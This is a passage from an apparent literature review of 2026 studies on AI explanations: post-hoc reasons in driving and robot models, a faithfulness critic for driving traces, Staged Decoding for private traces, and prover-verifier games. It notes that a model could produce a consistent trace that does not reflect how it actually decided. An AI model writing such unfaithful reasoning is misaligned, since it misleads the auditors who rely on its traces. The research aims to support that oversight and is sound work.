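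The ranking was similar for a robot arm. It completed 62.0% of its tasks with no reasons, 67.1% with reasons before the action and 69.2% with reasons after it. With ten trials on each of 90 tasks, the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

This method keeps or slightly improves accuracy, and it is fast. The driving model's reasons averaged 130 tokens and its command three, so stopping after the command cuts the output by a factor of about 44. The method requires written reasons for the training examples. The researchers measured the actions but not whether the explanations were accurate, so readers have no more reason to trust these explanations than those of any other system that explains after deciding. The method would be easy to try on deciding when to speak in a conversation, where Mendi and Bent trained their direct version on decisions alone.

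### Making the action follow from the reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) want a self-driving car's actions to depend on its stated reasons instead. They argue that this matters most in rare situations. If a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, it should stay in its lane when the tree is gone.

One study compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths. An annotator read the reasons the model gave in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the reasons did not.

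The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to score whether each part of a trace fits the others. It checks five links:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification for a move
- the justification and the chosen manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

They used the critic's score as a reward in further training. By their measure, faithfulness was 4% higher than with a leading method that only matches reasons to actions, and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. Driving performance stayed competitive. On edited images of unusual scenes, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to the change as a leading driving model did.

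The last result is the most useful to an auditor because it tests behaviour on altered cases. The faithfulness scores measure consistency, and Foutter and colleagues prove only that a faithful trace must be consistent. A model could compute its path in some other way and still write a perfectly consistent trace. The scores can therefore show that the reasons fit the scene and the action, but not that the reasons produced the action.

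The two driving studies are compatible. One improves ordinary decisions by making them without relying on the reasons, while the other lets decisions depend on the reasons and tries to make those reasons good enough to rely on. The improved reasons in the Li Auto experiment suggest that the second approach can work.

### Different weights for the trace and the answer

In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the reasoning before the answer but train the two separately. They wanted models' reasoning traces to follow instructions, such as not to repeat a password. The version that followed instructions best in its trace was usually much worse at doing so in its answer.

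Staged Decoding uses two LoRA adapters, which are small, removable sets of weights added to a model. The model writes its trace with one adapter, then the system swaps in the other, and the model reads the trace and writes its answer. The swap takes almost no time. The table shows the percentage of instructions that Qwen3-8B followed on a general test.

| Version | In the trace | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
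| Original model | 39.3 | 87.0 |
| Adapter best for traces | 76.3 | 47.5 |
| Adapter best for answers | 38.0 | 84.7 |
| Staged Decoding | 76.3 | 86.2 |

In a privacy test, the model had to keep passwords and the information they protected out of its trace, and reveal the information only to users who gave the right password. Qwen3-8B's privacy score for traces rose from 13.3% to 79.0%, and it still gave the information to users with the right password about 80% of the time. Replacing private details with placeholders, the method Green and colleagues had tried, gave almost perfect privacy but lowered the rate at which those users got the information to 70.6%.

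On mathematics problems that came with instructions about form, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.9%, and the other five models also gave at least a third fewer correct answers. Puerto and colleagues see this as a general conflict between reasoning well and following instructions, though they suspect that their small training set of school mathematics problems also contributed. The method also failed on the smallest model, whose overall privacy score on the password test fell from 42.1% to 22.6%.

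Staged Decoding makes a trace safer to store or show to an auditor because the trace contains less private information. It doesn't make the trace more faithful, and nobody has tested whether it makes it less faithful. One set of weights generates the reasons and another uses them to generate the answer, so a reader can't conclude anything more from the trace about how the model reached its answer.

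### A separate model for the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, go further and have a different model write the explanation. They start from a finding by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. It solved about 60% of them, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

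Kim and Lee train a solver only to get the right answer, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the solver's answer. A small verifier model estimates whether the rewritten solution is correct. To make the verifier harder to fool, the translator also plays a "sneaky" role in which it argues for wrong answers, and the verifier trains on the translator's output from both roles.

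| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model may have done unusually badly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, although the solutions became shorter and more structured.

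Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver found it. In mathematics this may not matter, because a valid proof shows the answer is right whoever wrote it. Training also penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, which favours leaving the solver's mistakes visible.

A decision to share contacts with housemates has no proof of that kind, because whether it is right depends on the user. A translator could set out the precedents clearly, but only the user could confirm that they apply. The model's reasons for deciding would still be unknown.
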